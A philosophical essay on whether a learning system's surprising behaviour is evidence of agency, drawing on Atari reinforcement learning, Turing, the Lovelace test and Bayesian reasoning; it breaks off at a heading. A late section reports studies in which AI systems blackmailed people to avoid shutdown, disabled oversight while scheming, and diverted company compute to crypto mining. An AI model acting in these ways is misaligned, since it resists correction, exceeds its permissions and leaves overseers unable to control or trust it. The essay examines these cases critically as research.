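# Whether designers' surprise at a learning system's behaviour indicates agency

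## Learning systems, surprise and the meaning of agency

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error, and these programs often behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Many of the known cases come from video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) compared programs on the Atari game Tennis. Some had practised for thousands of games, but none scored higher than a program that never pressed a button, which lost no points because it never really played.

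The Tennis program, included only for comparison, had learned nothing, and few people would call it an agent. Trained programs are harder to judge. A well-known one dug a tunnel through the side of the wall in Breakout, which looks much more like the behaviour of something with a plan. Some people take unforeseen play as a sign that the program acts on its own account, while others think it shows only what the designers did not know. To choose between these readings, we have to ask whose predictions the behaviour contradicted, and whether it becomes predictable again once an observer assumes the program has a goal.

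### Training by trial and error

Take a simple game in which a paddle slides along the bottom of the screen, a ball bounces between the paddle and a wall of bricks, and each broken brick earns a point. A conventional programmer would write rules for the paddle, such as "if the ball is to the left, move left". In reinforcement learning nobody writes those rules. The designers set up a loop, and the program goes round it many thousands of times:

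1. The program receives an observation, usually the current picture on the screen.
2. It outputs an action: left, right or stay. Early in training the choice is close to random.
3. The game moves on and returns a new picture and a reward, which is a number, here the change in the score.
4. The learning method adjusts the program's internal numbers, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

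After enough rounds the designers usually stop the adjustments. What remains is a policy, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions.

The fourth step hides a difficulty. Moving the paddle earns nothing in itself; the point comes later, when the ball hits a brick. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains one standard solution, Q-learning, through DQN, a program that reached human-level scores on Atari games in 2015. The program keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it shifts that estimate in the direction of an error term:

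R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount, a number that makes later reward count for less.

To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose that every estimate starts at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half of the error. The paddle moves right, which earns nothing, and then stays under the ball and scores. For simplicity, assume the point arrives at once and ends the sequence. Staying has an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so its estimate rises to 0.5. The estimate for moving right does not change on this first pass, because the situation it led to still had an estimate of zero. On the second pass, moving right has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so its estimate rises to 0.225. The program therefore comes to favour a move that has never earned a point directly.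 With more passes, the estimates for earlier moves rise too.

The designers choose the learning method, the reward, the discount, how often the program tries something at random, and the form in which it receives the screen. They do not specify what the paddle does in any given situation or tell the program afterwards what it should have done. The method is attractive because designers do not need to know the best moves, but for the same reason, some mismatch between what they expect and what the program does is normal. They can rarely work out the best play beforehand. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that looking one second ahead in an Atari game, with eighteen possible actions on each of sixty frames, takes about 10^75 simulated steps.

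Learning programs can also surprise researchers without playing cleverly. Bellemare and colleagues gave one program direct access to the console's memory, which holds the true state of the game, and were surprised that it did no better than programs that had only the screen image. They had been wrong about which information would help, and it would be odd to treat their surprise as evidence that the program was an agent.

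### Why Atari games

Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment, the software for these tests. It wraps an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. It outputs the screen (160 by 210 pixels), accepts one of eighteen joystick actions, and computes the reward, usually the change in score from one frame to the next. Because dozens of games share this interface, designers can tune a method on a few games and then test it on others not used for tuning. In the first tests, they tuned on five games and tested on fifty more. Learning programs beat simple baselines, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55.

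Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied, posed interesting problems, and came from an independent party, so that experimenters could not shape the test to suit their method. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) gave much the same reasons five years later. By then, most publications in the field drew their evidence from the platform, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

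The people who train a policy on these games did not write them and may know little about their quirks, so a game can contain effective moves that nobody on the team has thought of. People have also played these games for decades and have a settled idea of normal play, so a policy's play can look strange to them. Both facts make surprises more likely, but they are facts about the games and the people who know them, not about the policy.

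### What "agency" can mean

Definitions of agency vary in how much they require. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) quotes a minimal textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This includes thermostats. A slightly more demanding definition covers anything that learns and pursues goals, including a simple program that learns tic-tac-toe. The most demanding definitions require an agent to act on beliefs and desires, examine them, and revise them in the light of principles, as human adults sometimes do.

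Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, doubt that agency can be measured on a single scale. They list seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning from feedback, that a system can have to different degrees. On their view, a sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room both have some claim to be agents. A grain of sand carried by a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

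Butlin asks what the most minimal form of agency requires. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to produce some behaviour in response to an internal state, and has learned this partly because the state tracks something in the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets passes this test. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a program that learned to label photographs, also passes, because it acquired internal patterns that track pandas and those patterns lead it to output "panda". He concludes that the test is too weak, since AlexNet does not pursue any goal.

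On Butlin's account, AlexNet is not an agent because of how it learned. Its trainers supplied the right answer for every example, a method called supervised learning, and its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. The paddle program receives no right answers, and its moves change what it sees next. To do well, it has to learn moves that are worth making only for what they make possible later. Butlin therefore counts something as an agent exactly when it responds selectively to its inputs because of a process that involves learning and is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the process uses information about how outputs alter later inputs and works to increase some kind of feedback over whole episodes. This minimal agency requires neither consciousness nor reflection.

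Butlin's definition of agency depends on a system's history, which has some odd results. A policy that engineers have frozen after training still counts as an agent, because its moves result from the right kind of history. A copy made by supervised learning is not an agent on this definition, even if it outputs the same move as the original in every situation. Anyone who thinks agency should be visible in a system's present behaviour will resist this. Butlin replies that accounts based on the moment of action have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Whether or not this reply is convincing, the example is a problem for inferring agency from surprise, because the copy would surprise an audience exactly as often as the original.

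Some systems learn a model of their environment, which represents what situation follows from each action, and search forward through it before they choose. MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is an example. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such systems can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and choose on that basis. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, being able to model what one's possible actions would bring about, as the essential property of agency. The paddle program would probably fail that standard, because it stores how good each move is but not what the move leads to.

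In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replaces the yes-or-no question of agency with a profile along five dimensions. The table below applies these dimensions to a policy like the paddle program and to one that searches forward with a learned model. Some entries are Dung's own judgements about game-playing systems, and the others apply his criteria.

| Dimension | What it asks | Policy from Q-learning | Policy with forward search |
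|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Does the system seek out certain states across many situations? | Minimal: it has learned which moves are good | Higher: it works out the value of a move from its expected outcome |
| Autonomy | Does it start its own behaviour, and does it rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge? | Meets the minimum without prompting; learned play counts towards more | Much the same |
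| Efficacy | Does it affect the world without human help? | Low: it affects only a virtual world | Low, for the same reason |
| Planning | How far ahead do its decisions reach? | Minimal: a learned sensitivity to later reward | Higher, depending on how far it searches |
| Acting for reasons | Does it have beliefs, and can it reflect on its reasons? | No | Perhaps something like beliefs; no sign of reflection |

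Dung and Butlin disagree about the bottom right entry. For Dung, searching through a model is enough to put a system at the upper end of goal-directedness. Acting for reasons, as philosophers have traditionally understood it, requires beliefs that belong to the system as a whole, and probably an ability to consider one's reasons and accept or reject them. The disagreement is over how much of what is true of humans the phrase "for reasons" should imply, not over what the forward-searching program does.

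Dung's account of autonomy gives some support to inferring agency from surprise, because the less a system depends on what its designers built in, the more its behaviour is likely to surprise them. His account of goal-directedness counts against the inference. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he attributes a goal to a system when doing so helps an observer predict, understand or control what it does. A system whose behaviour stayed unpredictable whatever goal an observer attributed to it would score low on goal-directedness.

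Researchers routinely call any system that learns from reward an "agent", and critics object that this assumes the conclusion. The usage was already current in the mid-1990s, before modern neural networks, so it cannot rest on a discovery about them. Strictly speaking, training produces a policy, which maps observations to probabilities of actions. The network might compute that mapping by planning towards a goal that it represents internally, or through a bundle of reactions, each tied to its own kind of situation. Finding out which requires looking inside the network, but the word "agent" already suggests goal pursuit, so critics consider "policy" the more neutral term. Defenders of "agent" reply that changing a whole field's vocabulary is difficult and that an occasional reminder would be enough. A more substantial reply is that where reward is rare, a program gets nowhere unless it learns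 to take intermediate steps, so the association with goal pursuit has some basis. Butlin avoids the critics' objection because he argues for the label instead of assuming it, but his argument concerns a system's training and does not settle what kind of computation the finished policy performs.

### What hangs on the answer

Whether a learning system is an agent may affect its moral status. Philosophers call a being a moral patient if it matters for its own sake, and discussions of whether AI systems could be moral patients often focus on consciousness. Long, Sebo and colleagues also see a realistic chance both that "robust agency" is enough for moral patienthood and that some AI systems will have it in the near future. At the lowest level of robust agency, an intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states,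 and a rational agent can ask whether they are justified. Even intentional agency might matter morally, because a being with desires is plausibly better off when they are satisfied, whether or not it feels anything.

Long, Sebo and colleagues expressly set aside simple game-playing programs, such as one that learns tic-tac-toe, because these are agents only in a sense their argument does not rely on. They do cite MuZero and other game-playing systems as progress towards the relevant capacities, but an ordinary Atari policy seems to belong with the tic-tac-toe program. Each level of agency is defined by what goes on in the system's mind, if it has one, so a surprising move bears on moral status only if it is evidence of beliefs, desires or reflection.

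Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some existing systems may already have wellbeing, particularly programs that build planning and memory around a language model, and they question whether wellbeing requires consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys several philosophers who share this doubt, and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists robust agency among the possible grounds of welfare in a system without experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth, by contrast, fears people will credit machines with consciousness they lack, which could hamper efforts to control AI, divert resources to the "welfare" of things that have none, and leave users open to exploitation. Seth's concern is with consciousness, but moving too hastily from surprise to agency, and from there to moral standing,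 would risk the same harms.

Responsibility is different, because unforeseeability matters to it in its own right. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally transfers control of a device to its user through an operating manual that states what the device will do. A machine that keeps learning in use disrupts this transfer. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns by reinforcement and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which costs a good deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, yet be unable to predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon. Because the lift learns by trial and error, errors are part of how it learns and don't indicate a flaw in its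 construction. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, denies that such a gap must arise. She grants AI systems minimal agency at most, because the goals they pursue come from people. A system may set its own sub-goals, but its designers decided what those sub-goals serve. Chai and Railton agree that humans still set most of the end goals, but they don't think the idea of agency requires this. Popa applies her point to another of Matthias's examples, a robot pet that learns a new way of running about and injures a child. Its designers did not foresee the new way of running, but they knew that a toy must not hurt children and could have tested for that. Popa therefore holds them responsible, along with the institutions that approved the product.

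The two describe the same accident at different levels. The sequence of movements surprised everyone, but the breach of a safety norm was of a familiar kind. Popa's reply is strong where designers could foresee the type of accident, if not the instance, and weaker for the first accident of a type that nobody had imagined. She discusses a learning Mars rover that drives into a hole. She allows that designers may not anticipate the fall the first time, but asks that they provide for it in later designs, and she accepts that people should not take the blame for what they could not fully control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not produce a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

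Matthias's argument does not require machines to be agents, although he writes at one point that the erroneous behaviour of learning machines "must be attributed to the machine itself", which sounds like a claim about agency. He declines to discuss whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence because, he says, the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. The case he uses to introduce the problem also involves no learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician is not to blame, because he could not have seen the hole in time, but nobody supposes that the vehicle acted as an agent.

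## Arguments from surprise to agency

The question of who deserves credit for a machine's unforeseen results is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Her remark was about where the Engine's results came from, and left open whether they would surprise anyone.

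Surprise entered the discussion a century later. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation. He restated Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and replied that machines surprised him all the time because his calculations were often hurried or incomplete. He also asked whether people ever do anything "really new". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* illustrates this with a universe in which the laws of nature fix everything that anyone does. Nothing in it would be really new, yet events would still surprise its inhabitants.

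Turing went further in a 1951 BBC broadcast, which *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) examines closely. If a program led a machine to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, and that the originality did not lie entirely with the programmers. He was discussing thinking, not agency, but arguments from surprise to agency likewise credit the machine with a result because people failed to foresee it.

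Delacroix objects that Turing substituted surprise for originality. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend can prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her. An attentive mother can't predict what her toddler will do next, but she doesn't conclude that he is original. Delacroix also distinguishes trivial surprises, which come from our limited ability to store and process information, from non-trivial ones, which make people reconsider how they understand themselves or the world. A computer that corrects a hasty sum causes a trivial surprise. Turing's examples were of this kind, and she points out that mechanical devices have exposed mistakes in human calculations since antiquity.

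A learning system may produce even a non-trivial surprise without any effort to be original. Delacroix discusses a system that proposes new atomic structures for crystals, some of which could lead scientists to revise their hypotheses, and AlphaGo, a Go program whose 37th move in one game overturned assumptions that experts shared. In her view the experts, rather than AlphaGo, originated something, because they understood which assumptions the move called into question and were ready to see it as more than another legal move. On her account, originating something means interpreting what other people expect and challenging it while remaining intelligible to them. AlphaGo had only "operational" autonomy, like that of a pupil who has mastered long division.

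Delacroix is right to distinguish surprise from originality. Her further claim that machines lack the interpretive abilities originality needs is more open to dispute now than in 2021, when she made it, because conversational language models have since become widespread. The larger difficulty with applying her standard to agency is that it is so high. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets challenges nobody's expectations, yet it can count as an agent on Butlin's account of minimal agency. So even if Lovelace is right that machines originate nothing, some machines could still be agents.

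### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, sided with Lovelace and tried to turn her remark into a test for minds. They thought Turing had used "surprise" in a very superficial sense. They accepted that computers do things nobody intended, but said this happens only because programmers are not clever or careful enough, or because hardware occasionally fails.

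Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci give the example of a robot in a car factory, which *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015) quotes at length. A bug or hardware fault makes the robot attach a spare tyre to a bumper, and some designers happen to see the mistake as the first step towards a new kind of car. Bringsjord and his colleagues think it obvious that the robot did not originate the new car. *The Lovelace Test Responds* asks who did, given that the programmers merely made a mistake and the designers neither had the idea nor built the prototype. Delacroix's treatment of the Go experts suggests that the designers deserve the credit for recognising what the accident was good for, and that the accident itself needs no author.

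Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates the test as three conditions. A system passes if and only if:

- it produces some output;
- the output results from processes that the system can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error;
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced it.

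Whether trained networks pass the test depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can record every multiplication a network performs to produce a move, and can run the same computation again. If such a record is an explanation, no ordinary computer program will ever pass. Riedl reports a similar criticism, that anyone with the resources to build a system could, given enough time, also explain its output and, for a learning system, deduce the data that led to it. If an explanation must instead be something a person can follow, such as "it moved left because it had learned to aim for the gap", many networks pass. They include AlexNet, which Butlin treats as a non-agent, because its designers could not have followed in detail how it labelled a photograph. The test therefore does not separate agents from other systems under either definition of an explanation.

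Bringsjord has since said that the test needs updating because of deep learning. In the Mind Matters interview *Thinking Machines?* (2020), he proposes replacing the actual developers with an ideal observer who has complete command of everything that went into the system. If even this observer could not account for the output, the system would be truly astonishing. The proposal stops a system from passing merely because its developers are ignorant, but it also makes the test very hard for people to pass. Bringsjord compares a successful machine to the novelist John Updike, because neuroscientists have no idea how Updike's brain produced a page of his writing. But those neuroscientists are actual observers who know little about his brain. An ideal observer who knew everything about it might be able to explain the page, and Updike would then fail the test.

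Later in the interview with Mind Matters, Bringsjord accepts that trained networks are black boxes, so a defender could claim they already meet one of his criteria. He answers that the tasks are too simple. We can define perfect play in Go, and an algorithm for it exists in principle, even if running it would take too long. The same goes for keeping a car in its lane. He thinks writing a novel is different because we have no algorithm for it. This reply adds a requirement to the three conditions. Because the requirement concerns the task, not how a particular system performs it, it would also exclude the best move a human Go champion ever played.

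### The argument from learning

Turing had another answer to Lovelace, which he gave towards the end of the 1950 paper: a machine might learn. This is a better starting point for an argument about agency, because it offers a reason why the source of a behaviour might lie in the machine. The argument can run as follows:

1. The designers did not specify the behaviour.
2. So its source lies in what the system learned.
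3. So the behaviour is the system's own, in the way that an agent's actions are.

Surprise is weak evidence for the opening premise, because people are often surprised by what they have specified when they have not worked out the consequences. A program that prints the thousandth digit of pi does exactly what its instructions require, but few programmers could say beforehand which digit will appear. Turing was similarly surprised by machines because he did his calculations hurriedly.

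In reinforcement learning, the premise that nobody specified the behaviour is usually true. Nobody specified the tunnel in Breakout, or routine moves such as sliding the paddle a little to the left to meet the ball. If the argument shows that the tunnel belongs to the policy, it shows the same of every other move that training produced, and surprise only draws attention to one of them. The premise also needs a qualification, because the designers chose the reward, and digging a tunnel is an effective way to earn it. Robert J. Marks, who interviewed Bringsjord, makes a similar point about AlphaGo, which played Go as its programmers designed it to do.

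The fact that designers did not specify a behaviour does not show that the system learned it, because the behaviour may have other sources. Some policies choose a small share of their moves at random. A fault in the game may turn an ordinary move into a spectacular one. The surroundings can also contribute. An evolutionary search for an oscillator, for example, produced a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby equipment. Requiring a behaviour to be repeatable rules out random moves and temporary hardware faults, but not the many software bugs that repeat perfectly.

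A behaviour can belong to a system even if its origins lie outside the system. Critics may also object that whatever a system learned came from its data or its game, so the real source lies further back. But the same objection would apply to people, who also owe their characters to things they did not choose. List (2024) likewise observes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that nobody would have free will if it required control over the whole causal history of one's personality, preferences and beliefs.

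The last step is the weakest, because calling a behaviour a system's "own" can mean either that its causes are inside the system or that the system is its author. List notes that judges distinguish a premeditated crime from harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident. The sleepwalker's movements come from inside the sleepwalker's body, and nobody else specified them, but judges do not attribute them to the sleepwalker's free will. A reflex is similar. Learning is not enough to make a system the author of its behaviour, since AlexNet's labels result from what it learned but serve no goal of its own.

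For List, an intention makes the difference to whether an action occurs, but not to whether a reflex occurs. When someone raises an arm to vote "yes", for example, the arm would stay down without the intention, and it would still go up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. Completing the argument from learning requires showing something comparable for the policy, such as a state that represents breaking through the wall, without which the policy would not dig. That requires evidence about how the policy works, which the designers' surprise does not provide.

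Many unpredictable things are ones nobody considers agents. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, obeys simple laws, but a tiny difference in its starting position grows until forecasts fail. A random number generator is unpredictable by design. A bug can baffle a team of programmers for weeks. Agents can also be predictable. List prefers not to drink alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because they know his reasons, but he still chooses it. So unpredictability is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency, which leaves only the weaker claim that it makes agency more likely.

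### The route through creativity

Some people argue that a policy must be an agent if it does something surprising, because surprising behaviour is creative and only an agent can be creative. Whether this argument works depends on what "creative" means.

Creativity can be a property of products. Riedl cites the philosopher Margaret Boden, who proposes that creative systems produce things that are valuable, novel and surprising. Surprise here means realising that something one thought highly improbable has happened. A tunnel through the bricks meets these conditions for somebody who had never thought of it. So might a crystal structure from Delacroix's example, or the misplaced tyre on the car. If "creative" describes only the product, calling the tunnel creative doesn't settle whether the system that made it is an agent.

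Other philosophers define creativity more narrowly. Berys Gaut, whom Delacroix quotes, describes it as a kind of making that "involves flair" and yields something original and valuable. He also argues that creative activity needs some degree of understanding, so computers could not be creative if they were incapable of understanding. On a view like this, calling the tunnel creative requires knowing what kind of process produced it. If creativity also requires agency, then inferring agency from the tunnel's creativity is circular, because agency must be established before the tunnel can be called creative.

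A defender could reply that we often recognise creativity before we have a theory of it. Someone who reads a brilliant short story does not check whether its writer is an agent. This is reasonable because we already know that human writers are agents, but whether a game-playing policy is an agent is the question in dispute.

The word "creative" covers so much that Bringsjord and the composer and programmer David Cope could agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it was creative. Bringsjord reports that Cope would call a machine creative if it solved a problem in a way that surprised people. Bringsjord rejects this. He places problem-solving at the bottom of a scale. Above it is improvisation, in which a machine takes something that people made for one purpose and does something completely different with it, and above that is genuine origination. When Marks suggested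 that AlphaGo would be creative if it could play checkers without further programming, Bringsjord was willing to call that creative, but only in the problem-solving sense.

Riedl's version of the test avoids some of these problems. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a list of constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat, then decides whether the system has met them. A referee excludes demands that would be unrealistic for an average person. Evaluators add constraints until the system fails, and its score is the average number of challenges it passed. A sceptical evaluator can pick constraints they expect to defeat the system, so any surprise comes from a prediction made in advance, not from a feeling afterwards. In 2014 Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass. Language models now routinely write stories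 to such specifications, but people still disagree about whether those models are agents, which suggests that the test measures an ability without settling whether the system is an agent.

### Is agency in the eye of the observer?

On one view, agency is relative to what an observer can predict, so there is hardly any gap between surprise and agency. Its proponents often cite video games. Computer-controlled characters seem clever when they are new and mechanical once a player has learned their routines. People can seem mechanical too. A strong player of a fighting game can learn a friend's habits so thoroughly that beating the friend feels like beating the computer, and an even stronger player may say the same about beating the first player. Similarly, a user whose software malfunctions can feel that something hostile is at work, while the programmer sees a bug. If the difference lies only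 in what each observer knows, a sufficiently powerful predictor would not see human beings as agents.

Defenders of this view qualify it by saying that a thing gives the impression of agency when we cannot make any useful prediction about it, even a probabilistic one. Dice do not seem like agents, even though nobody can predict them, because we know how they are random and can state the odds. A tornado that repeatedly turned up wherever someone fled might seem to have a mind.

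If the tornado really did keep following someone who was trying to escape, we would naturally look for whatever was steering it. Perhaps the person's own movements were disturbing the air. We would be trying to explain why the tornado tracks its target, which is behaviour an observer could predict quite well. In the game example, a player who always makes the same mistake seems robotic, but one who reliably makes the right move for reasons we can follow does not. Play may therefore look mechanical because of predictable error rather than predictability itself. Understanding how a system works does not necessarily remove the appearance of agency either. Someone who writes a simulated robot that hunts for food may know every line of its code and still find it natural to say that the robot is looking for food.

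The uncertainty view may explain well why people attribute agency. As an account of agency itself, it implies that a person would stop being an agent as soon as somebody understood them well enough. Some defenders accept this implication, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that moral status depends on agency, because a being could then lose its moral status when someone else learned more about it.

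A more careful version of the view holds that we attribute a mind to a system when a description of its goal is much shorter than a description of its workings. "It is trying to win", for example, is far shorter than the full list of numbers in a network. This version is more plausible, but it no longer relies on ignorance alone, because the short description also has to fit what the system does. The swings of a double pendulum are hard to predict, but no short description of a goal fits them.

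### List's alternative to unpredictability

List thinks free will requires three things: the system is an intentional agent, it has alternatives to choose from, and its intentional states control what it does. To find out whether a system has them, he thinks we should ask whether it is best explained as having them, not whether it is unpredictable. Like Dung, he draws on Dennett, but he adds that good explanations of this kind can be evidence of real agency without being what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive.

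On this account, deterministic software can still have agency. A program's exact physical state may allow only one next move, even if a description of its beliefs and goals leaves several open. List holds that agency belongs at that broader level of description, where we explain choices by reasons. A reason can make a choice both free and easy to predict, as his order in the restaurant shows.

List does not attribute free will to everything that people can describe in terms of goals. A chess computer appears to choose the move it rates highest, but we can also describe it as a device that turns each position into exactly one next position. Because that description works just as well and is arguably simpler, he sees no need to treat the computer as making choices. He acknowledges that if stating the rule for the next position requires referring to how the computer rates moves, the description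 may still rely on the language of choice.

An Atari policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward resembles List's chess computer, so he would probably not credit it with free will on that basis alone. But he allows that a system may qualify if it is so complex that explaining it without goals is practically infeasible. What is feasible depends on the observer's limits, and better tools for studying networks could later make a non-intentional explanation of some systems feasible. List differs from the uncertainty view because he requires the intentional explanation to succeed, not just every other explanation to fail.

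### Unpredictable moves, predictable outcomes

In two essays from 2008, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an ordinary player facing a chess champion. The player cannot predict the champion's moves, since anyone who always could would play at least as well, but can predict with great confidence that the champion will win. If the opponent moves at random instead, the moves are just as hard to predict, but the ordinary player will probably win. The combination of uncertainty about the moves and confidence about where they lead reveals the champion's skill.

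The Breakout tunnel and a policy that jitters in a corner may both be unexpected, but the tunnel impresses people more because it leads to a high score. An observer who assumed that the Breakout policy was "trying" to score would have predicted that result. The assumption makes sense of an otherwise isolated oddity, and it can be tested because it implies that the score will be high in the next game too.

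Some systems that are not agents also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable outcome. Nobody can predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but the casino will be ahead at the end of the year because the odds favour it over many spins. A ball dropped into an uneven bowl takes a path that is hard to forecast, but gravity brings it to rest at the bottom. An outcome is strong evidence of agency only if chance and simple physical forces would rarely produce it and the observer predicted it beforehand. The prediction has to come first because anyone can look back at a sequence of moves and invent a goal that they served.

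### Goals that nobody designed

A more recent version of the argument starts from goals instead of moves. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, an organisation developing an alternative to today's AI systems, introduces the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that designers did not explicitly specify. It contrasts with explicit agency, which engineers build in openly, for instance by running a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is complete.

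LawZero traces implicit agency in large language models to two stages of their training. First, a model learns to predict human writing, much of which expresses goals. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the model at particular tasks, which LawZero thinks pushes it to act more like a coherent agent. One of the essay's examples is a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that their AI agent had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted the company's computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The company's security staff were the first to notice.

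The steps in the incident suggest a goal because they fit together. Mining cryptocurrency requires computing power, and the system had obtained some. The researchers' surprise is not evidence of agency, since a random fault could also have surprised them by opening an outside connection. Their failure to foresee the behaviour supports only describing the goal as "implicit".

Designers can also foresee behaviour that they did not design. In another of LawZero's examples, researchers at Anthropic gave several language models access to a fictitious company's email, including material the models could use for blackmail, and then threatened to shut them down. The models resorted to blackmail. Nobody had trained them to do this, but the researchers had built the scenario with such behaviour in mind. LawZero interprets the result as a sign of a drive towards self-preservation, but acknowledges that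 parts of the set-up were contrived and that a Claude model stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. In a study of scheming that LawZero also cites, the researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", so the main goal came from the instructions and the models supplied only the sub-goals, such as disabling oversight.

Sceptics could say that a model trained on human writing is reproducing what characters in such situations tend to do. LawZero treats this imitation as one source of the agency, not a rival explanation. The two readings lead to different predictions when the situation changes. If the usual way to reach a goal stops working, a system that is pursuing that goal should find another, including ways its training text does not describe. LawZero concedes that the studies have mostly found signs of implicit agency without establishing where it comes from.

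The term applies only partly to Atari-playing policies. A policy that digs a tunnel to raise the score uses a method its designers did not foresee, but it pursues a goal they chose when they made the score the reward. The term would better fit a policy that competently pursued something other than the score.

### How much should surprise change our minds?

If surprise cannot prove agency, it might still be evidence for it. Bayes' rule says how strong that evidence is. Let S stand for the surprising behaviour. Then:

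P(agent | S) / P(non-agent | S) = P(agent) / P(non-agent) × P(S | agent) / P(S | non-agent)

The left-hand side is the odds that the system is an agent after the observer has seen S. It equals the odds beforehand multiplied by the probability of S if the system is an agent, divided by the probability of S if it is not. The size of the surprise does not appear in the formula, so an extremely improbable event leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally improbable under both hypotheses.

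Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a system is an agent, and thinks an agent would surprise its designers with probability 0.6 and a non-agent with probability 0.5. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the surprise raises the probability of agency from 50% to about 55%. Now suppose the observer also predicted the outcome correctly, and that this combination has a probability of 0.6 for an agent but only 0.1 for a non-agent. The ratio becomes 6 and the probability of agency about 86%. The table adds two more cases and a more sceptical starting point. All the figures are invented for illustration.

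| Evidence | Probability if agent | Probability if non-agent | Ratio | Result from 50% | Result from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| Surprise, with a correctly predicted outcome | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 40% |
| Surprise, when designers would understand an agent's goal well | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38% | 6% |
| Surprise, with a correctly predicted outcome, where the non-agent is a set of trained reactions | 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.09 | 52% | 11% |

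Surprise can even count against agency, as the third row shows. If designers understood a system's goal as well as List's friends understand his taste in drinks, an agent would surprise them less often than a faulty machine would.

Repeated surprises add less evidence of agency than they seem to. Ten independent plain surprises, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2. That would raise a 50% probability of agency to roughly 86%, as much as a single surprise with a well-predicted outcome would. But designers who have misunderstood one feature of a game will be wrong about it repeatedly, and ten surprises that result from the same misunderstanding are little more evidence than one.

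The last row matters most for Atari because it changes what "non-agent" means. A probability of 0.1 is reasonable when the non-agents are things like dice and pendulums, which seldom get high scores. But a policy made of many separate reactions, with no goal represented anywhere, could dig the same tunnel and earn the same score, because training strengthens whatever reactions raise the score. An observer who knew how the policy was trained would predict a high score whether or not it was an agent. To tell the two apart, the observer needs a situation in which they would behave differently, such as a version of Breakout in which digging a tunnel no longer raises the score.

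## How researchers measure surprise

Applying Bayes' rule requires a probability assigned to a behaviour before it happened, but designers who say a program surprised them seldom give one. Their reports mix what they expected, how confident they were and how strange the result felt. Some researchers have tried to make judgements of surprise stricter by setting conditions for them. Others replace them with a number computed from a stated prediction.

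### A test that depends on surprise

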